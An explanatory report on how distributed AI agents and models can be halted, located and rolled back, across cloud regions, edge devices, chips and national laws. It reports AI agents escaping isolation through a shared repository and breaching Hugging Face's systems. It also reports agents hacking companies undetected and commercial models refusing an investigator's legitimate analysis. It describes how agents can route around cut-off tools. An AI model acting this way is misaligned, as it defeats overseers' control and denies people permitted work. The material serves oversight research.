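# Shutting down and reversing AI workloads across cloud, edge devices and national borders

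## What it means to stop and reverse a distributed AI workload

An AI workload is a running computing job that trains or uses an AI model, together with the programs and data it needs. A workload is distributed when it runs on separate machines, often in several countries and under several owners. Shutting it down means stopping it so that it does not restart without a new decision. Reversing it means bringing the system, its data and its effects back towards an earlier condition. Lawmakers and journalists tend to use "kill switch" for any mechanism meant to halt a system on command, so the term covers very different devices and legal powers.

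A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. An AI agent joins a model to a program that carries out the model's requests through tools such as code, browsers and accounts. This split between model and program is important for stopping an agent. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that when a user tells a model to send an email, the model only emits a request. The program can send the email because it holds a credential (a password, key or token) for the email account.

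Most large models run in the cloud, on rented computers grouped into regions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a region as a separate geographic area containing several groups of data centers, each with its own power and networking. AWS isolates regions from one another, and customers who want copies of their data in two regions must arrange that themselves. Other models run locally on edge devices such as phones, vehicles, shop servers and sensors, which often have unreliable connections.

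### An example deployment

In a hypothetical service made of ordinary parts, a US developer runs a large model in cloud regions in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore and sells access to it. A German firm uses the model in an agent that orders stock, pays suppliers, answers customers' messages and updates sales records for shops in several countries. The firm runs the agent program in Ireland, on servers rented from another cloud company. The shops have 10,000 small devices between them. While a device has a connection, it passes requests to the program in Ireland. When the connection drops, the device runs its own small open-weight model, answers what it can, and stores orders to send later.

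A request from Ireland may end up in any of the developer's three regions. AWS already sells this kind of routing. According to its documentation page *Global cross-Region inference*, customers pay about 10% less if they let AWS process their requests in any supported commercial region worldwide instead of within one geography. The logs stay in the region where the request began. A rule that forbids a named region does not block this routing, because AWS sets the region to "unspecified" when it checks permission for the global route. The customer has to block that value instead.

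### Shutdown, suspension, rollback and reversibility

A shutdown lasts until someone decides otherwise. If the host in Ireland switches off the agent's server and an automatic process restarts the program ten minutes later, the agent has not been shut down. A suspension is a temporary halt meant to end when stated conditions are met, such as the German firm fixing a fault in the ordering logic. Either kind of halt should leave the system in a safe state, in which it causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can release heat and pressure that the running process controlled. The equivalent for the shop agent is stopping after it charges a customer but before it records the sale.

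Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version or saved state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three things called rollback: reverting a fact stored inside the agent, compensating for a task that broke off halfway, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Few of the systems in the survey offered any rollback, and fewer still could undo outside effects. The German firm can reinstall last week's version of its agent in minutes, but it may still owe money for everything the newer version bought.

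Reversibility is a matter of degree, measured by how much of the earlier state anyone can restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an AI agent overwrites a shop's price list, the shop meets the first two requirements if it kept a copy and can write to the database, but the third fails once a shopper has paid a wrong price. The shop can then only offer compensation, such as a refund, which leaves some difference that the affected party agrees to accept.

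Cloud contracts use "reversibility" more narrowly to mean the customer's ability to take its data back and leave the provider. The German firm could use that right to move everything out of Ireland without undoing any of the orders.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply. He presents the list as a schematic that is neither complete nor in the order a shutdown should follow.

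The US developer controls the model and can stop it from generating anything more, either for the German firm's account alone or for every customer. The agent then gets no new instructions, but the program in Ireland may still carry out the old ones. If the model has just produced a restocking plan of forty purchase orders, the program can place all forty. The small model in the shops has separate weights, which the developer does not control.

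**The interfaces to tools.** The German firm, as the deployer, controls most of these interfaces. It can revoke the agent's credential for the bank account, and the model cannot restore that access through its output. Perez argues that an operator can impose a halt here even when the model's output amounts to resistance, because the program is conventional software that conventional measures can stop. He also notes that if only one tool is cut off, the program may retry, substitute another tool, or send the task through a different channel. An agent without the bank account could still email a supplier and ask for delivery on credit. To halt the agent this way, the firm must therefore know every tool it can use and cut off access to all of them together.

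Both the German firm and its host in Ireland can switch off the program's server, which ends the program's work on that machine. The model continues to serve the developer's other customers, and anyone with a copy of the program and its credentials can start it elsewhere. Switching off the server also starts 10,000 copies of the small model in the shops, because the devices there cannot distinguish a server shutdown from a lost connection.

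If the developer switches off the model's servers in all three regions, inference ends for every customer. The program in Ireland keeps running, as do tool calls already issued. If only the Frankfurt servers are shut down, perhaps because a German authority ordered it and has no power over the other two regions, requests go to Virginia or Singapore, and a shopkeeper may notice only a slower answer.

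Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the typical controller of the chips. Neither has much control over chips already in a data center, because export controls govern who may acquire them, not how the owner uses them. Researchers have proposed chips that would stop or slow down unless someone kept renewing their operating license. These proposals concern the specialized processors that run large models, but the program in Ireland and the devices in the shops can run on ordinary processors.

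A utility or the data center's operator can cut the electricity, which stops every machine on that supply, whoever owns it, but machines elsewhere keep running. *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article in the financial technology press by A-Team Insight, lists trading systems, settlement and compliance archives among the services that may share infrastructure with the target. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs investigators would use to reconstruct what the agent did.

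The shop devices don't fit this list neatly, because each one has the model, the program, the processor and the power cord in one place. A shopkeeper can stop everything on a device by unplugging it. But stopping all 10,000 devices this way means unplugging each one, and a remote command can't reach a device that is offline.

Perez's six sites of interruption are not always enough. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez treats that channel as an additional site. In the shop example, no single party controls all six sites, and Perez surveyed forty legal instruments and found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

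### What a halt leaves in place

By the time anyone acts, the agent may have sent messages, paid invoices and changed records. Halting the workload at any of the six sites does not undo these effects, even when the changed records are in the German firm's own database.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "action commit" for the moment when a tool call crosses the system's boundary and becomes visible or hard to compensate outside it. This moment separates stopping an action from reversing it. For a payment to a supplier, for example, the model emits a request, then the program prepares the transfer and submits it to the bank. Until the program submits the transfer, the German firm can block the payment locally, without anyone else's help. After that, the firm depends on the bank or the supplier to return the money.

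Operators also cannot always stop an action before the commit, even when their software has a button for it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that pausing, cancelling or timing out a run did not reliably stop actions already under way.

Messages are the hardest to reverse. The firm can delete a message from its server, but the customer who read it still knows what it said, and Waghmare and Sufi classify such disclosure as something no backup can undo. Changed records are often easier to reverse, but restoring an old copy can also do damage. In one of their database experiments, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before, but it also destroyed the other person's work.

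### Why redundancy works against an off switch

Engineers build services like the shop agent to keep running after the loss of any one part. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) defines redundancy as duplicating components, communication paths or processes so that one can make up for the failure of another. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a related aim, a system that keeps working even when something it depends on is impaired. Much of this depends on failover, the automatic transfer of work to other machines when some stop responding.

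Failover moves work elsewhere when a server stops responding. It does this whether the server has burned out or a court has ordered it off, unless someone has also changed the failover settings. A-Team Insight, writing about a proposal for emergency powers over British data centers, expects the same of financial applications: traffic may shift to another region, backup environments may start, queued tasks may continue, and the application may degrade instead of stopping.

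Each extra copy of a service makes an accidental outage less likely, but it also makes a shutdown command less likely to stop every copy on the first attempt. If each of *n* copies is down with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the service fails by accident only when all the copies are down together, which has probability *p*ⁿ. With three regions, each down 1% of the time, that is one in a million. If a shutdown command works on each copy with probability *q*, again independently, it stops all of them with probability *q*ⁿ. At 99% per region, the developer's three regions all stop with a probability of about 97%, which is tolerable. For the 10,000 shop devices, a command that works 99.9% of the time leaves ten running on average, and the chance that every device stops is about 1 in 22,000.

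### Control over distributed systems

That calculation's weak point is its assumption that the copies are independent. Copies that share a dependency can stop together when someone withdraws it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a distributed system is not inherently uncontrollable. Halting one instance ends the wider activity if the other components depend on it, or if operators can interrupt those too. Isolation boundaries, coordinated authorization, monitoring and shutdown procedures can all preserve the ability to intervene, but Sienicki and Sienicki insist on judging that ability against the whole process, including whatever can continue after individual components stop.

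The shop agent example partly supports this view. The agent runs on machines on three continents, but its permissions come from one account with the US developer and a small set of credentials that the German firm manages. If the developer closes the account and the firm revokes the credentials, a copy of the program that restarts in another region cannot call the large model or use the bank account.

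Clouds also have central points. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes the control plane, which adds, changes and deletes resources, from the data plane, which does the resources' work. Many global AWS services have their control plane in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1*. This gives an operator a central place to act, but that place can fail. One such failure, on 19 and 20 October 2025, lasted about fourteen and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Peter Sayer, reporting for Network World, quoted the company's notice that the trouble extended to global features that relied on Virginia, including updates to IAM, AWS's system of access permissions. An operator uses such updates to withdraw a program's access. Because AWS designs running resources to keep working when a control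 plane fails, an outage there can leave a workload running without the means to stop it.

Redundancy can even make a shutdown easier to order. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organization may have full authority over a system and still hesitate to stop it because it has no other way to do the work. If the shops can keep selling with the small offline model or on paper, the German firm can more easily decide to halt its main agent early. That benefit disappears if the fallback has the same fault. Redundancy makes a shutdown harder when it consists of spare copies of the faulty agent.

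All of this assumes that someone has recognized the danger in time and knows where the workload is running. In the example, no one has all the information. The developer sees an account and a stream of requests, the host in Ireland sees a rented server, and the German firm knows which devices it shipped but not which are offline at a given moment with orders waiting to go out.

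## Finding what is running, where, and for whom

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an intrusion into its servers without learning who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company reconstructed the timeline in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, revoked the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But it could not identify the model behind the agents, or tell whether that model ran on a provider's servers or was an open-weight model that the intruder ran without a provider.

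The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to them four days later. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been investigating a problem of its own. It saw the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

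For several days, Hugging Face knew about the harm but could not find the workload that caused it. OpenAI, which controlled the workload, did not know it had harmed Hugging Face. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it did not know whom to ask to stop them at the source. A court willing to order a halt would not have known whom to name in the order.

### What an inventory must list

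Halting a workload always requires a target, such as a server to switch off, a credential to revoke or a person to call. A usable inventory for the shop agent would have at least five parts.

| What to list | In the shop example | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model copies and their versions | The large model in three regions, the small model on 10,000 devices, and any backups | The US developer for the large model, the German firm for the small one |
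| Servers | The agent program's server in Ireland, the model's servers, and standby machines for both | The host in Ireland and the US developer |
| Credentials | Access to the bank, email, suppliers, sales records and the developer's model | The German firm |
| Dependent services | Tills, stock records and customer messages that fail or fall behind if the agent stops | The German firm and the shops |
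| Responsible people | Someone at each company who may order a halt and answers the phone at night | Each company, for its own staff |

A written list of servers goes out of date quickly because cloud services add and remove machines as demand changes. The German firm would do better to generate the list from its host's systems at the time of the halt, then check it against records made for other purposes. The host bills for every running server, so a machine that is on the bill but not on the list is worth investigating. If the bank's log shows a login from an unfamiliar address, another copy of the program may be running with the same credential.

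Model copies are harder to match. An operator can compute a hash, a short number derived from a file's contents, and look for files with the same hash on other machines. This finds only exact copies, because even one round of further training, or compression to fit a smaller device, changes the hash. The firm also needs to know when each shop device last connected and whether it has orders waiting to go out. A device that has not connected for a month may be broken, stolen or still serving customers.

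The German firm could gather most of this information if its two suppliers cooperated. A regulator or a victim starts with much less, but several laws and proposals would give them information they could look up.

### Public registries

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, creates a database of high-risk systems, meaning systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The provider must register a system before putting it on the market, and public authorities that use one must register too. Each entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. Police and migration systems go into a section closed to the public. Registration was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and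 the Council agreed to postpone the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

The contact details would help someone who needed to order a halt. However, an entry describes a product and does not list the servers that run it, the copies in use or the credentials those copies hold. Most AI systems also fall outside the high-risk uses. The German firm uses its agent to order stock and answer customers, so it would probably have nothing to register.

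China's filing system, in force since March 2022, began with recommendation algorithms and now also covers generative AI services offered to the public if they could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It must update the filing after changes and cancel it when the service ends. The regulator can therefore identify the company behind each covered service. The system does not cover an agent that a company uses only for its own purchasing, and like the EU database, it does not show which machines run a service or where they are.

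The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wants governments to register the models themselves. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued that developers should disclose their large models in confidence to the government, which could then keep unregistered ones off the market. Hadfield was still arguing for registration in 2026, and it remains a proposal. Such a registry would include the US developer's large model, but it would be much less useful for finding a private copy of that model or the small model in the shops.

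State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asks state agencies for advice on widening the set of incidents that developers must report after the fact, but it creates no registry. It refers to agents that worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies. A developer can report an incident only after connecting it to its own system, and OpenAI had not made that connection when Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly.

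### Identity checks on cloud customers

A provider that knows too little about its customers may have to cut off all of them to block a few. This happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify their customers. Before a customer used enough capacity to train a very large model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method, contact details and intended use of the capacity. The operator would also have had to log the network addresses from which the customer connected, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut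 down the customer's workload.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

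Commerce has since issued a rule on remote access, meaning the use of advanced chips over a network from another country. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Malaysia and Singapore are among the countries concerned, and the chip maker Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide. The US developer's Singapore region could therefore face checks that its Frankfurt region does not.

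All such checks identify whoever rents the computers. In the shop example, the host in Ireland would have the German firm's name on file, which a regulator would need once it had traced a harmful payment to that server. But a criminal using a stolen account appears under the victim's name, and a company running its own servers has no cloud provider to check it. Hugging Face's problem came earlier, because it had a log of actions but no server or account that it could tie to a known company.

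### Identifiers for agents

An identifier attached to the agent itself could in principle close that gap. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, just as a registration number identifies one aircraft rather than every aircraft of that model. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications, its past incidents, or whom to contact to shut it down.

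If the shop agent sent a supplier an order for 9,000 umbrellas, the supplier could look up the identifier and call the German firm before shipping anything. The firm could then find the instance in its logs and stop it without stopping the others. Companies that deploy agents would issue the identifiers. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest for agents that make financial transactions or contact people.

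No general law requires anyone to adopt the proposal, so adoption depends on incentives. For example, a bank could refuse payments from agents that lack an identifier. This works only if the agent discloses that it is an agent. An intruder can drop its identifier, copy someone else's or pass as ordinary software, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers doesn't need the company to accept its identifier. Identifiers would help most when an honest operator's agent malfunctions. They would have been of little use to Hugging Face unless OpenAI's test system had attached them to all outgoing traffic and prevented the agents from removing them.

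### Locating a chip from signal delay

Another approach is to track the hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They rate the technology for tracking chip shipments as ready to use. But a shipping record only shows where a chip was first delivered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

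A chip's owner could falsify an address, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time between sending and receiving. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

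*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. In ordinary optical fiber, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, so the same delay gives 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is the safe one to use when someone may be cheating, because radio links and some newer kinds of fiber carry signals at close to the vacuum speed.

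The chip is usually much closer than the bound, since cables take detours and every device on the way adds delay. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by answering slowly but cannot make it seem closer. The method therefore suits export checks. Suppose the developer bought chips for Singapore and someone may have diverted them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A landmark in Singapore could not get a reply from Shenzhen in under 17 milliseconds, so a reply in 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen. A slow reply would prove little, because a chip in Singapore might also answer late over a congested network.

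With a single landmark in Frankfurt, a 10-millisecond reply leaves London, Rome and Warsaw all possible. Several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. Even so, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that scale, 1 millisecond of unexplained delay is a large error, equal to 100 km of fiber. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not always from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. A shutdown order may depend on whether the chip is in Singapore or Johor.

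The method also depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could use an ordinary computer next to the landmark to respond on behalf of a chip on another continent. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, so whoever runs the scheme has to decide how to handle missing responses.

In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking built into the chip their lowest readiness rating, for technology without a working prototype. That rating now looks too pessimistic for the timing method. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates location from communication delays and operating data. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU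 Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The tool is software, so it still falls short of the tamper-resistant hardware that Barnett and colleagues had in mind.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, in order to catch smuggling to China. Representatives introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 (Legis1). By August 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). The text that House and Senate negotiators released in December also includes it (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till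 Kina*, 2026). As of 9 December, the bill still had to pass both chambers.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" and let it choose which kinds are acceptable. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timed signals from a trusted landmark server. The version that passed committee in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that this is too slow. She also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back in time. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her point about surprise applies to any inspection.

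In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor of the Act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. The demonstrations and Nvidia's own tool are better evidence than Foster's recollection. They make it hard to argue that country-level checks on connected chips are infeasible, but they do not show how well tracking would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

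Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to Clipper, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that access, though the government had repeatedly called Clipper secure. Nvidia says its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

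Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules these out. They quote a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This answers the charge about kill switches, but it is a weaker answer to the comparison with Clipper. Clipper's flaw was unintentional, and the extra code and protected key that every chip would need could also contain mistakes.

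CAIS Action Fund argues that timed signals can verify location without enabling government surveillance. The measurement supports this because the signal's delay indicates distance and reveals nothing about the model or its data. A tool that also collects operating data can reveal more, depending on what it sends and who receives it.

If the clause on kill switches remains, the Act would help someone find a chip but would not require any means of stopping it. Foster says he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate. The current Act would also provide an incomplete inventory. It covers only exported chips, which excludes the developer's servers in Virginia, and confirming that a chip is in Frankfurt would not show whose workload it is running.

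### Running a model takes far less hardware than training it

Many of these proposals look for large concentrations of advanced chips. This is a good way to find where someone could train a leading model, because training needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. But once the weights exist, each copy needs only enough hardware to hold them and serve its own users.

Running a model can take far less hardware than training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on more than 16,000 H100 chips. Its 405 billion weights take up about 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte each, so the compressed model can run on a single standard server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Training used about 2,000 times as many chips as that server has.

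Thresholds designed for training therefore miss almost all the places that can run a model. S.B. 1047 defined a computing cluster as connected machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 100,000 of them. The eight-chip server that can run Llama has about 1/12,500 of the threshold capacity. Lowering the threshold enough to include that server would also bring in universities, hospitals and many ordinary companies, but would still miss the shop devices, which run smaller models on ordinary processors.

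When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models refused to analyze the attack records because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. This kept all the attack data inside the company, which helped the investigation, but it also meant that no outside model provider could observe the requests or close an account. An attacker can run a model in the same way, and Hugging Face could not rule out that the July attacker had done so.

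The limit is less severe for large services. One server can run one copy, but serving millions of customers or thousands of busy agents takes many servers, which use a lot of electricity and have to be paid for. The developer's three cloud regions would be hard to hide. Checks on cloud customers and chip locations can therefore help find most of the computing power behind a popular service, which may be enough to carry out an order to suspend it. These checks are much less effective for stopping every copy, because the last copy may be on a machine too small for anyone to register. Decentralized networks, which split a model across computers with many different owners, make the search even harder.

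Barnett and colleagues similarly write that if dangerous models already exist, governance has to concentrate on inference, and measures aimed at training become less relevant. They hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread, and they give monitoring of consumer hardware their lowest readiness rating. Most of the plans they assess depend on securing model weights and restricting open release, so that there are fewer copies to look for. That is no longer possible for the small model in the shops, because people have already downloaded copies that nobody can list. The German firm can list only the 10,000 copies it installed.

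## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

Suppose a regulator has traced a run of harmful payments to the German firm's agent and knows which server it runs on. To stop the agent, the regulator needs the legal power to order someone to act. Laws on stopping AI contain three kinds of provision. A public power lets an authority order a halt. A private duty requires a company to halt its system in certain circumstances, whether or not an authority has intervened. A design duty requires a system's builder to include a way to stop it.

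A law can give an agency the public power to order a shutdown, give a company a private duty to shut down a dangerous product, or impose a design duty to build in a way to stop it. It can do any of these without the others. With only a public power, an agency may order a halt that the company has no technical means to carry out. With only a private duty, the company decides for itself whether its product has become dangerous enough to shut down. With only a design duty, the product may have a working stop button that no outsider has the power to make the company press.

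### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez looked for these devices in forty instruments, including statutes, an executive order, international agreements, technical standards and the safety policies of AI companies. He chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, which excluded older laws that also cover AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws against particular outputs, such as deepfakes. The survey includes a White House accord of 29 September 2026, but his check of which countries had no AI statute dates from July. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, so the sample is weighted towards that narrow subject.

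Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only three (the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, ending a license or ordering a company to stop breaking a rule. None of the forty covers the servers a deployment runs on, the chips in them or the power supply.

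General law can also stop an AI system, though the survey does not count it. In a separate study of incidents, Perez found 41 in which a court had stopped an AI system, 28 on public-law grounds and 13 on private-law grounds. In 2020, for example, an Italian court held that the delivery company Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change.

The incident study also shows how often a lack of legal authority prevents a shutdown. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and kept 1,213 incidents. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those, a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it required was missing, and in 506 cases that was legal authority.

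Among agents, the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. This is a reason to pair any new power over agents with a design duty. However, half of those 30 cases involved vehicles, and only six involved software agents like the one in the shops. The figure of 506 also depends on Perez's decision to code harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible.

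### The EU AI Act

The shop agent falls outside the EU's high-risk category, but it would become high-risk if the German firm also used it to screen job applicants. Article 14(4)(e) would then require the firm, as the system's provider, to build in a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the agent in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. It also gives no public authority the power to use the button, which is for the human overseer whom the deployer appoints.

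The Act also places duties on private companies. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct it, which can mean disabling, withdrawing or recalling it. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its own use of a system if it has reason to think that the system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the company itself decides whether its duty applies. The provider also writes the instructions, and the deployer has no independent way to find risks that the instructions leave out.

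A company can also take on these duties by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system. If the German firm sold another developer's hiring tool under its own brand, article 25 would make it the tool's provider. The original developer might still run the tool but would owe the firm only cooperation, information and technical access, mainly for assessing compliance. Perez points out that the duty to act can therefore pass to the company less able to stop the system.

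Public authorities get their powers from the rules on products on the market. Under article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must act itself. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and article 83 covers formal faults such as missing documentation. Under article 81, if the Commission finds that a national measure against a non-compliant system is justified, every member state must restrict that system.

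Perez classes these as powers over whether a product can be on the market. They can also affect a running system, because the Act defines "recall" to include disabling a system's use. But the procedure allows fifteen working days, so it is poorly suited to stopping an agent that can place forty orders a minute.

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary Code of Practice for these models also commits signatories to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each signatory judges the risks of its own model.

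The postponement to 2 December 2027 covers the duties in articles 14, 20 and 26 for the listed high-risk uses, but not the powers in articles 79 to 83 and 93, which kept their original date of 2 August 2026. Article 82 therefore has little to apply to until the high-risk requirements take effect.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Under article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the article only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company that receives an order may have no such function to activate. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, without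 a dedicated body, could work in a real emergency.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam comes closest to a complete legal arrangement for shutting down AI systems. Article 12 of its AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall on their own initiative. Systems already in use have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, but the state can suspend a system earlier if it finds a risk of serious harm.

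China's shutdown powers developed out of content control. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 rules on AI companions and similar services go further, requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Both sets of rules target services, so they would probably not cover an agent that a company runs only for its own purchasing.

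| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Who judges that it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseer, using a stop the provider built | No fixed event | The overseer |
| EU, article 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Provider |
| EU, article 26(5) | Deployer, for its own use | Reason to think use as instructed presents a risk | Deployer |
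| EU, articles 79 to 83 | National authority | Risk to health, safety or rights, or a formal breach | Authority |
| EU, article 93(1)(c) | Commission | Commission finds the measure necessary | Commission |
| Korea, article 60(3) | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency, subject to the recipient's "good cause" |
| Vietnam, article 12 | Developer and provider, or the authority | Serious incident | Whichever of them acts |
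| China, 2023 rules | Regulators | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Regulators |
| China, 2026 rules | Provider, or regulators | Major security threat, or refusal to correct | Provider, or regulators |

### US law in force

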